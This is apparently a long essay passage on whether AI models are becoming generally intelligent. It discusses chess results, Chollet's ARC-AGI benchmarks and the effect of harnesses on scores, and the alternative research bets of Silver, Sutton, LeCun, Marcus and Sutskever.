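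A third response is that these results don't matter, because a general system can call a chess engine or write one. All the tests above withhold engines, and a model that could run Stockfish would beat every human. Using a calculator doesn't make an accountant less competent, so for chess this response is a complete answer. For a new board game with known rules, the model could write a search program, although it would also have to write a good value function. But someone deciding whether to move to another city has no simulator to search and has to imagine the consequences. If weak chess comes from trouble with imagined positions, an engine hides that weakness but doesn't fix it. Using tools also takes skill. o4-mini scored 23 points lower when it had to request the board and the legal moves than when the prompt included both.

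### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common picture of AI progress as a scale with narrow systems at the bottom, human-level intelligence further up and superintelligence at the top. The futurist Ray Kurzweil reflected this picture when he expected narrow AI to broaden gradually until it matched people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any way of weighing all these goals and environments against each other is arbitrary. One formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number.

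They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors within a single field that few humans would make. So neither a silly mistake nor an excellent result on one test proves whether a system has general intelligence.

Deep Blue is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at chess and worse at nearly everything else, so ranking them overall requires deciding how much chess should count. Even within chess, Queen finds better moves than Sol, but its explanations more often describe tactics and patterns that aren't on the board, so often that it would be very odd in a human grandmaster. On a five-point scale for getting such concepts right, Queen scored 2.76 and Sol scored 3.61, though Sol was the judge.

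Almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit this view, which is a weakness in a theory. It would count against the view if the strangeness faded as models improved, and at chess some of it has. The models that are better at code also tend to be better at chess, and the newest general models no longer struggle against opponents that move at random. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's discussion of IQ tests offers a reply, which is that abilities may rise together within one kind of system, as they do among humans, without giving a scale that fits other kinds. A single scale might therefore work tolerably well for comparing language models with each other but not for comparing them with Deep Blue.

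Even without a single scale, we can compare chess engines and general language models by whether progress on one task brings progress on others. Chess engines have improved for seventy years without getting better at anything else. General models gained hundreds of rating points at chess within about a year, and improved at mathematics and programming over the same period. Their developers may have added some chess to the training, but the models did not become chess specialists.

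## ARC-AGI-3: games no player has seen before

Chess is a poor test of how well a system learns something unfamiliar, because every developer knows the game and every language model's training data covers it. François Chollet designs tests with problems that nobody could have prepared for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly able to generalise. Skill at a known task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, which Chollet defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

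He also wrote a formula. In outline, leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high if what worked in training doesn't work in the test. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, and both start with 2 units of priors. If one needs 3 units of experience and the other needs 48, the first scores ten times as high, because the score is divided by priors plus experience, which is 5 for the first and 50 for the second. These units are made up, while Chollet's come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces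 it. Nobody can calculate his exactly for a real system.

A chess engine does badly on every part of this measure. Deep Blue had large priors, since its designers put the contents of chess books into its chips. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules but needed 44 million games. Most positions in an engine's games resemble ones it was built or trained for, so generalisation difficulty is low. The measure also averages over many tasks, and an engine has no skill at nearly all of them. Someone who learns draughts in an afternoon would score higher, despite playing it far worse than the engine plays chess.

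*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. As *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out, Chollet's definition also makes general intelligence a scale, not a property that a system either has or lacks. Chollet can still think that current methods won't get far up that scale.

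### Two rounds of coloured grids

Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that loose objects fall to the bottom. People average about 30 seconds per task.

Larger language models made very little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then did far better. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models without such reasoning still did badly on the test in March 2026. Pretraining alone therefore seems to have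 come close to a ceiling on this test, and developers got past it by changing how they trained and ran the models.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes. The best models now score above 90% on both tests, but the foundation suspects that some of this comes from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent thousands of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation found one clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

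Targeted practice can produce a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters trained only on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format.

### What a player meets

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move and click any cell. The game waits for the player between moves. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do.

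In a made-up example, pressing a key moves an orange square four cells up. Another key has no visible effect. When the square crosses a white mark, a pattern in the corner of the screen rotates. The player has to guess that the pattern should match another one elsewhere, test the guess and notice when the level ends. The next level adds a complication, and later levels combine everything the player has learned.

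The designers tried to prevent both people and machines from relying on what they already knew. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and green never means "go". The designers assumed only that players understand things like solid objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate programs for each game put together.

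Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder and use many mechanics that the public ones lack.

### How the score works

Each completed level earns

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the score is (10/20)² = 25%. At 30 actions it would be 11%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

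Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. If a model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2 but takes twice as many actions on level 3, it gets a quarter of the credit for level 3. If it then gets stuck on level 4, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25%. A model that finishes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, however efficient it is.

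To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model scores at least 4% on any level it completes within this limit. The foundation calls the limit's effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level itself. But a model that runs out of actions on level 2 cannot try the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

The human baseline comes from more than 450 members of the public, about ten per game, who played each game once without instructions. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. On 14 April 2026 the foundation replaced this with the median result of the people who completed the level, using the slower of the two middle results if the number of people was even. It also allowed scores of up to 115% on a level, so that a very good player could make up for one bad level. ARC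 Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one game an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route. By its estimate, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize often says that humans solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person did. In its published figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. OpenAI estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%. *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure that gave the result they wanted. This criticism of the 100% figure is fair, but AI systems still scored far below 48% at launch.

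### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The launch scores below use the revised rules. Scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's list of results, except the two for GPT-6 Astra, which come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the scores are for the 55 private games used to test commercial models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
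| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list of results doesn't specify which harness (the software that connects a model to the game) was used for each score. Its GPT-6 score is the one from the Provider Adapter harness, so the later scores may also come from it.

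Scores hardly moved for several months after the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the result both scandalously good and scandalously bad, and noted that if the trend on the chart continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. With the more generous harness, saturation took less than two months.

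The scoring rule makes the rise look more sudden than it may have been. A model that completed the same levels as GPT-5.6 Sol in half the actions would score about four times as much, or 31%, which is roughly what Claude Opus 5 scored. Opus 5 surely also finished more levels, so using fewer actions doesn't fully explain its score. This is another case where steady improvement in the parts of a task produces a jump in the overall result.

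Most models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 10.05% in September.

### What the two harnesses change

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its models, unlike a person playing a new game, could not remember what they were thinking two moves earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 frames at a time.

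OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

ARC Prize now tests with two harnesses. The Standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own settings to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. Astra's scores were:

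| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning was switched off. So for Astra, keeping track of what it had already worked out mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

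TNW objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although these scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Astra's 62.7% is also above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average person, and it was achieved on harder games.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any customer can use, provided that the developer reports them and their cost. This seems the right place to draw the line, because a model that remembers its own thoughts, as a person does, isn't using a trick specific to these games, while a hint about what to look for would give it part of the answer.

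Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, up from 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones.

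The example shows less than that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the foundation names as the researchers' targets. If TR87 was also new to them, their harness carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed completely on another. BP35 wasn't simply too hard, since at least ten of 14 people got through six or more of its nine levels, though only two finished it. The test does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, so its near-zero scores at launch had some other cause.

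### Rules written in shorthand

Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize credits much of this to a habit that it noticed in Astra's play. As the model explored a game, it turned what it saw into a compact set of logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand for recording the state of the game and planning moves. In the made-up game above, the notes might read:

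```
K1: sq up 4, stop at wall
sq on +: rotate P 90
P = Q -> exit open
```

With rules like these, a player can plan a sequence of moves before making any of them. If an action has an unexpected result, the player can correct the rule that was wrong.

MuZero also learned how its games worked, but it stored this knowledge in a neural network trained separately for each game, on as many as 20 billion frames. Astra wrote down its world model during its first attempt at a game, without any change to its weights. This is close to what Chollet means by acquiring a skill efficiently. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* argues that explicit symbols can help AI systems build reliable models of cause and effect, and that such systems would be better as hybrids of symbolic programs and neural networks. Astra's shorthand suggests that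 a language model can supply at least some of the symbolic part itself.

### Whether scale closed the gap

ARC Prize did not expect existing ideas to be enough for general intelligence, and in late 2025 its home page read "New ideas still needed". In a 2025 trial of three hidden games, the best AI entry scored 12.58%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, similarly concluded from this trial that systems which did well at static puzzles still lacked the autonomous learning that is central to human intelligence. Before language models mastered his benchmark, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

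That result supports the view that the gap is one of degree. The harness changes neither what a model learns from nor how it learns, so it isn't a new method by the definition used here. Three companies also passed 97% within about ten weeks of each other, which would be surprising if the result had depended on one company's secret discovery.

It is much harder to say that scale was the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better ideas. On ARC-AGI-1, four years of larger models raised scores by only five points before reasoning models arrived, which is another reason not to credit scale with everything.

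### Whether the models had practised

Small games with clear endings are well suited to reinforcement learning. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them without ever seeing a private one. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep it off the official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what companies train on. It already suspects that something similar happened with the first two tests.

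The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Several models that do well at ARC-AGI-2 score under 10% on ARC-AGI-3, as expected if only some companies had practised. Astra's improvement was also uneven. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra got better at long pieces of knowledge work but worse at banking support and scientific programming. But the models with low scores are often smaller or cheaper, and some companies' models may simply handle long tasks better than others.

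Practice would not make the result worthless, because the private games have mechanics that the public ones lack, so a model can't win them by recalling solutions. At the least, it must have learned a general way of exploring small unfamiliar games, much as AdA did within its 3D world. The result doesn't show whether that skill extends beyond such games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, but that game is the sequel to a well-known one.

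### What the games leave out

The ARC-AGI-3 games last minutes and have only a handful of controls. Nothing changes until the player acts, everything appears on one small screen, and a win is unmistakable. The decision whether to move to another city has none of these features. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of Chollet's whole approach, that it risks measuring aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The games also leave out tasks like research, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

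The score also leaves out much of Chollet's own formula. It counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the computation it uses or the enormous amount of text it learned from beforehand. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $20 per game. People also start with years of experience and a long evolutionary history, so nobody knows what a full comparison would show. A perfect score shows that a model learns a new game in as few moves as a person, but not that it acquires skill as efficiently.

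ARC Prize takes a similar position. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra's result, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published. But according to TNW, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

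These statements are consistent, because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games could never cover every such skill. It also says that the gap between AI and people changes as models improve, so new tests are needed. A critic could call this moving the goalposts, since no result on any one test would settle whether AI has reached AGI. The position would be more persuasive if the foundation said in advance what evidence would settle the question.

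A test in a new format would be more informative than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Models that had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scored almost zero when ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with games, and a harness that discarded their earlier reasoning explains only part of the drop. People coped with the change without preparation. If the models that now score above 97% also scored near zero on the next unfamiliar format, and scores recovered only after developers trained new models, each recovery would look like skill gained from more training data. If the current models did well immediately, that would be strong evidence that they had acquired a more general ability to learn.

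## The laboratories betting on a different method

Some of the field's best-known researchers don't expect current methods to produce such a general learner, and several have left large companies to build something else. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of their work in the AI publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and "just a hunch" that such a crude strategy can't lead to superintelligence.

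The researchers disagree about what is missing. David Silver wants AI to learn without human data, Richard Sutton wants networks that never stop learning, Yann LeCun wants networks to predict something other than words and pixels, and Gary Marcus wants to add explicit rules. Ilya Sutskever expects new ideas to matter more than size, but has said little about what those ideas are.

### Silver's return to the method that won at games

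David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In January 2026 he left Google DeepMind for his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human data is running out, because developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text that could improve a strong model. They add that no text contains undiscovered theorems or technologies. Human feedback has a similar limit, because people who judge an answer before seeing its consequences will reward only ideas they already appreciate. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the expert commentators all thought its 37th move was a mistake, but it was a key to AlphaGo's win. Kahn points out that human raters might have marked such a move down.

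A system that learns by trial and error makes its own data, which improve as the system does. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Outside mathematics, they propose rewards based on measured consequences, combined according to what the user wants. Suppose a fitness assistant earns one point for every 1,000 steps its user takes and loses two for every hour of lost sleep. If it persuades the user to walk 5,000 steps at midnight and the user loses two hours' sleep, it gains 5 − 4 = 1 point. When the user complains, the system raises the penalty to three points an hour, and the same advice now scores 5 − 6 = −1. A little human feedback can therefore steer a lot of learning. But the method needs frequent results, which long projects don't provide.

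Silver therefore rejects scaled-up language models but still holds that games and general intelligence are continuous. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes a plan to reach superintelligence with the methods that succeeded at games, and three of the six new cofounders worked on AlphaStar. If Silver is right, the gap is one of degree for reinforcement learning but one of kind for pretraining on text.

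The 2025 paper is more cautious than the company. Silver and Sutton admit that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended reality, and they attribute the breadth of language models to human data. They want to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery, and they think today's technology is a sufficient foundation. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, promise "No pre-training. No imitation." They note that AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 once it learned purely from self-play, but that result applies only to Go. AlphaStar and AlphaProof, which they also list among Silver's successes, started from human examples.

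Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, which reflects investors' confidence in Silver. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, demonstrations or benchmarks to check that confidence against. Its median date for a first public result, most likely in a game or simulation, is February 2028.

Another win in a simulation would add little to what AlphaStar showed. Silver would have much better evidence if an agent started from random behaviour and learned something it could use outside its simulator, such as a language or a law of physics. If such agents work only in their simulators, or can handle a broad range of tasks only after pretraining on text, he is wrong about human data.

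### Networks that go on learning

Sutton, Silver's co-author, has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". If the hypothesis is right, Silver's simulators will leave out things that matter. Silver and Sutton agreed about experience in 2025, but they are now betting on different sources of it.

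Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before they release it. Anything it learns in use has to fit into its prompt or its notes. Sutton wants continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use without erasing what the model learned before. Two known problems stand in the way:

- Catastrophic forgetting: training on a new task overwrites what the network needs for old ones.
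- Loss of plasticity: after training on many tasks, the network gets worse at learning anything new.

In 2024 Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta published experiments on loss of plasticity in *Nature*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. In one configuration, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The performance of a simulated walking robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also deteriorated when friction changed repeatedly.

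Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to the usual training algorithm. The program keeps a running score for each hidden unit, the network's basic element:

usefulness = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A unit with an output of 0.9 and weights of 0.01, 0.02 and −0.01 scores 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Every so often the program resets a few of the least useful units. It gives them random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so the change doesn't disturb the network's answers. It then protects them from another reset for a while so they have time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn new tasks.

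Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The photograph experiments don't establish that, because they measured how well the network learned each new task, not whether it retained the old ones. Resetting units that currently contribute little could even erase knowledge the network will need later. The networks were also tiny compared with Oak Lab's target, a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

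Other researchers agree with Sutton's diagnosis. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten have argued over whether language models could learn continually. Some think this requires an architecture that the models lack. Others reply that the weights already change during reinforcement learning, and that companies freeze them for practical reasons, since a model that learned on the job would need a separate copy for each customer, and each copy would have to start learning again at every upgrade. One reader adds that continual learning is of little use unless it is quick. A worker who needs five to ten demonstrations of a task is employable,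 but a system that learns a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000.

One could test Sutton's claim by giving two versions of a model the same job for several months, one with frozen weights and good notes and the other with weights that keep changing. If the frozen version kept up, continual learning would matter much less than he thinks. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games from its own notes, but each game was short, and a job that lasts months involves far more detail than a page of shorthand can hold.

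### Predicting a representation instead of the pixels

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs. He thinks that AI needs a world model learned from sights and sounds as well as text, and that predicting every detail is a bad way to learn one.

Suppose a ball in a video is about to roll into one of two squares, with equal chances. If 1 stands for a square that contains the ball and 0 for an empty one, the next frame is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which shows half a ball in each square and is never correct. A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to every possible token. But no program could list every possible frame of a video, and most differences between frames, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, don't matter.

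LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, compresses what the system has seen (x) into an array of numbers, and another copy of it, E′, does the same for what comes next (y). A predictor P tries to get from the first array to the second, given an action a. Training reduces

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

which is the distance between the predicted array and the actual one. The encoder can drop the leaves, since nothing in the loss requires it to reproduce them. But it could also cheat by turning every input into the same array, which would make the loss zero and the model useless. To prevent this, Meta's versions for video make E′ a slowly updated average of E and don't let training adjust it directly.

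MuZero also predicts hidden states, but only for one goal, while a JEPA needs no reward and could in principle serve many goals. To plan, a JEPA system encodes a picture of the desired result, tries sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose final predicted array is closest to the encoded picture.

This works to some extent on real robots. Meta's researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. When given pictures of the intermediate stages, it succeeded in about 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box. According to Transformer, the model had not seen the objects before.

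Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, so the result is good evidence that video can teach a model something useful about physical movement, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence. LeCun and his colleagues hope to extend such planning to abstract goals like entering a new market, but according to Transformer it is limited for now to fairly short, specific tasks. There is also no obvious goal picture for a successful product launch, as there is for a pile of boxes.

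A JEPA would support LeCun's view only if it beat models that predict words or pixels on long tasks, after training on similar amounts of data, and if its lead grew with the length of the task. If robots built on language models performed just as well, that would be evidence against his view. SIMA 2 already suggests that text helps an agent act in simulated worlds, since much of its general knowledge came from Gemini.

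### Rules that apply to anything

Marcus accepts that neural networks are good at recognising patterns, but thinks general intelligence also needs symbols and rules that work on any input. Since the 1990s he has used the example of a small network trained to copy even numbers in binary, so that 0010 gives 0010 and 0100 gives 0100. If it then receives 0011, it tends to output 0010, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. A program with the rule "output = input" copies odd numbers correctly without needing any examples of them. Marcus proposes hybrids in which networks handle perception and association, and symbolic components store facts and apply rules.

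Case and Danger offer recent evidence for this. Their program AlexNot contains no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which they report is higher than either system's score alone. So the two approaches make different mistakes, at least on cheap hardware. But the best language models score far higher, at a much higher cost, without a symbolic component designed for the puzzles.

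It is hard to say which systems count as hybrids. AlphaProof combines a neural network with Lean, which uses symbolic rules, so Marcus could fairly claim it as a success. A language model that writes and runs a program could count too. If every model with access to a computer is a hybrid, his prediction has largely come true and is no longer much help in identifying what is missing.

A narrower version of the claim is that designers must build in the symbolic part because networks won't reliably develop one by themselves. If that is right, hand-built hybrids should stay accurate on unfamiliar problems where language models do not, even if the models can write their own programs. The results in mathematics favour the models so far, although the models relied on Lean, which is itself a symbolic system that people built. A general model using Lean in a simple loop did as well as one in an elaborate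 hand-designed workflow.

### The age of research

Sutskever helped to start scaling, so he is harder to dismiss as an outsider to it. In 2012, his work on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, showed what large networks could do, and he later co-founded OpenAI. Transformer quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

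In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career and thought models resemble the first. This is close to Chollet's complaint about skill gained through extensive experience.

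Learning to drive shows the size of the difference. Transformer mentions a teenager who qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered over 200 million miles, more than 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap in learning, because most of Waymo's real-world miles were paid trips rather than driving for training, and the teenager had already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Even so, a large difference probably remains.

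A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 at the time. GPT-3's training took almost exactly the same number. If the estimate for the brain is anywhere near right, people get far more generality out of the same amount of computation, and a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the difference. The reason could be a better learning algorithm, richer experience or knowledge that evolution built in. Only a better learning algorithm would clearly support Sutskever.

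Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by January 2026 at a reported valuation of up to $30 billion, according to Kahn, but it has not disclosed a method. Sutskever has therefore named a deficiency but offered no mechanism that anyone else could test. A model that needed about as few examples as a person across many kinds of task would show that the deficiency can be fixed. Whether scaling or a new idea had fixed it would depend on how the developers built the model.

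### Theorems that human data did not contain

The most obvious reply to all five critics is that scaled models keep gaining abilities they were supposed to lack. Silver and Sutton gave new theorems as an example of what human data could not supply. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and volunteers certified the proof in November 2026. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

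OpenAI's proof of a problem in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, has had less public scrutiny. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

These results make it hard to maintain that a system pretrained on human writing can't help find anything beyond that writing. They are strong evidence against Ineffable's proposal to discard human data. They are much weaker evidence against the 2025 paper, in which Silver and Sutton credit AlphaProof and DeepSeek's models with starting the shift to learning from experience. Developers now train language models extensively on problems with checkable answers, so Silver and Sutton can reasonably say that trial and error supplied what human data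 could not.

Mathematics also lets a system skip experiments, which Silver and Sutton consider essential in science. They observe that an agent trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might explain physics in Newton's terms, and that people got beyond those terms by running experiments. A proof checker can find an error in a proof, but not in a theory of matter. The proofs are also weak evidence of whether a model can keep learning for months or plan a robot's movements, the abilities Sutton and LeCun say are missing.

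### Adding the missing part to a language model

Another reply is that developers could add whatever is missing to existing models. Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* argue that a new paradigm could be combined with language models, or with far more imitation than human brains use. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and long-term notes to language models, each of which once looked like an alternative to these models or something they obviously lacked.

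This reply is plausible, but it is closer to Sutton's view than it seems. If Google made Gemini's weights keep changing safely during use, Gemini would be learning by a new method, even if it kept its name and most of its code. Sutton would have been right that something was missing, even though the companies could add it without starting again, as they claimed. Longer notes or more frequent retraining, however, would not change the method.

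Developers could adopt some of the critics' ideas more easily than others. A language model can already call a symbolic program, and a JEPA could supply the language model with a model of the physical world. Continual learning might require changes to the whole network, but could start from pretrained weights. Only Silver's proposal rules out building on a language model, because he wants to remove human data from training.

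### How soon a new method might arrive

Alexander grants the critics their premise in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) and denies that it makes AGI remote. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years can expect to last about T more. A common version of it, which reproduces his figures, gives the chance that no comparable breakthrough has come after t more years:

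chance of none = T/(T + t)

The transformer, the type of network behind language models, was nine years old in 2026. The chance that nothing comparable appears in the following three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of a successor by 2029 is 25%.

| Size of the breakthrough needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
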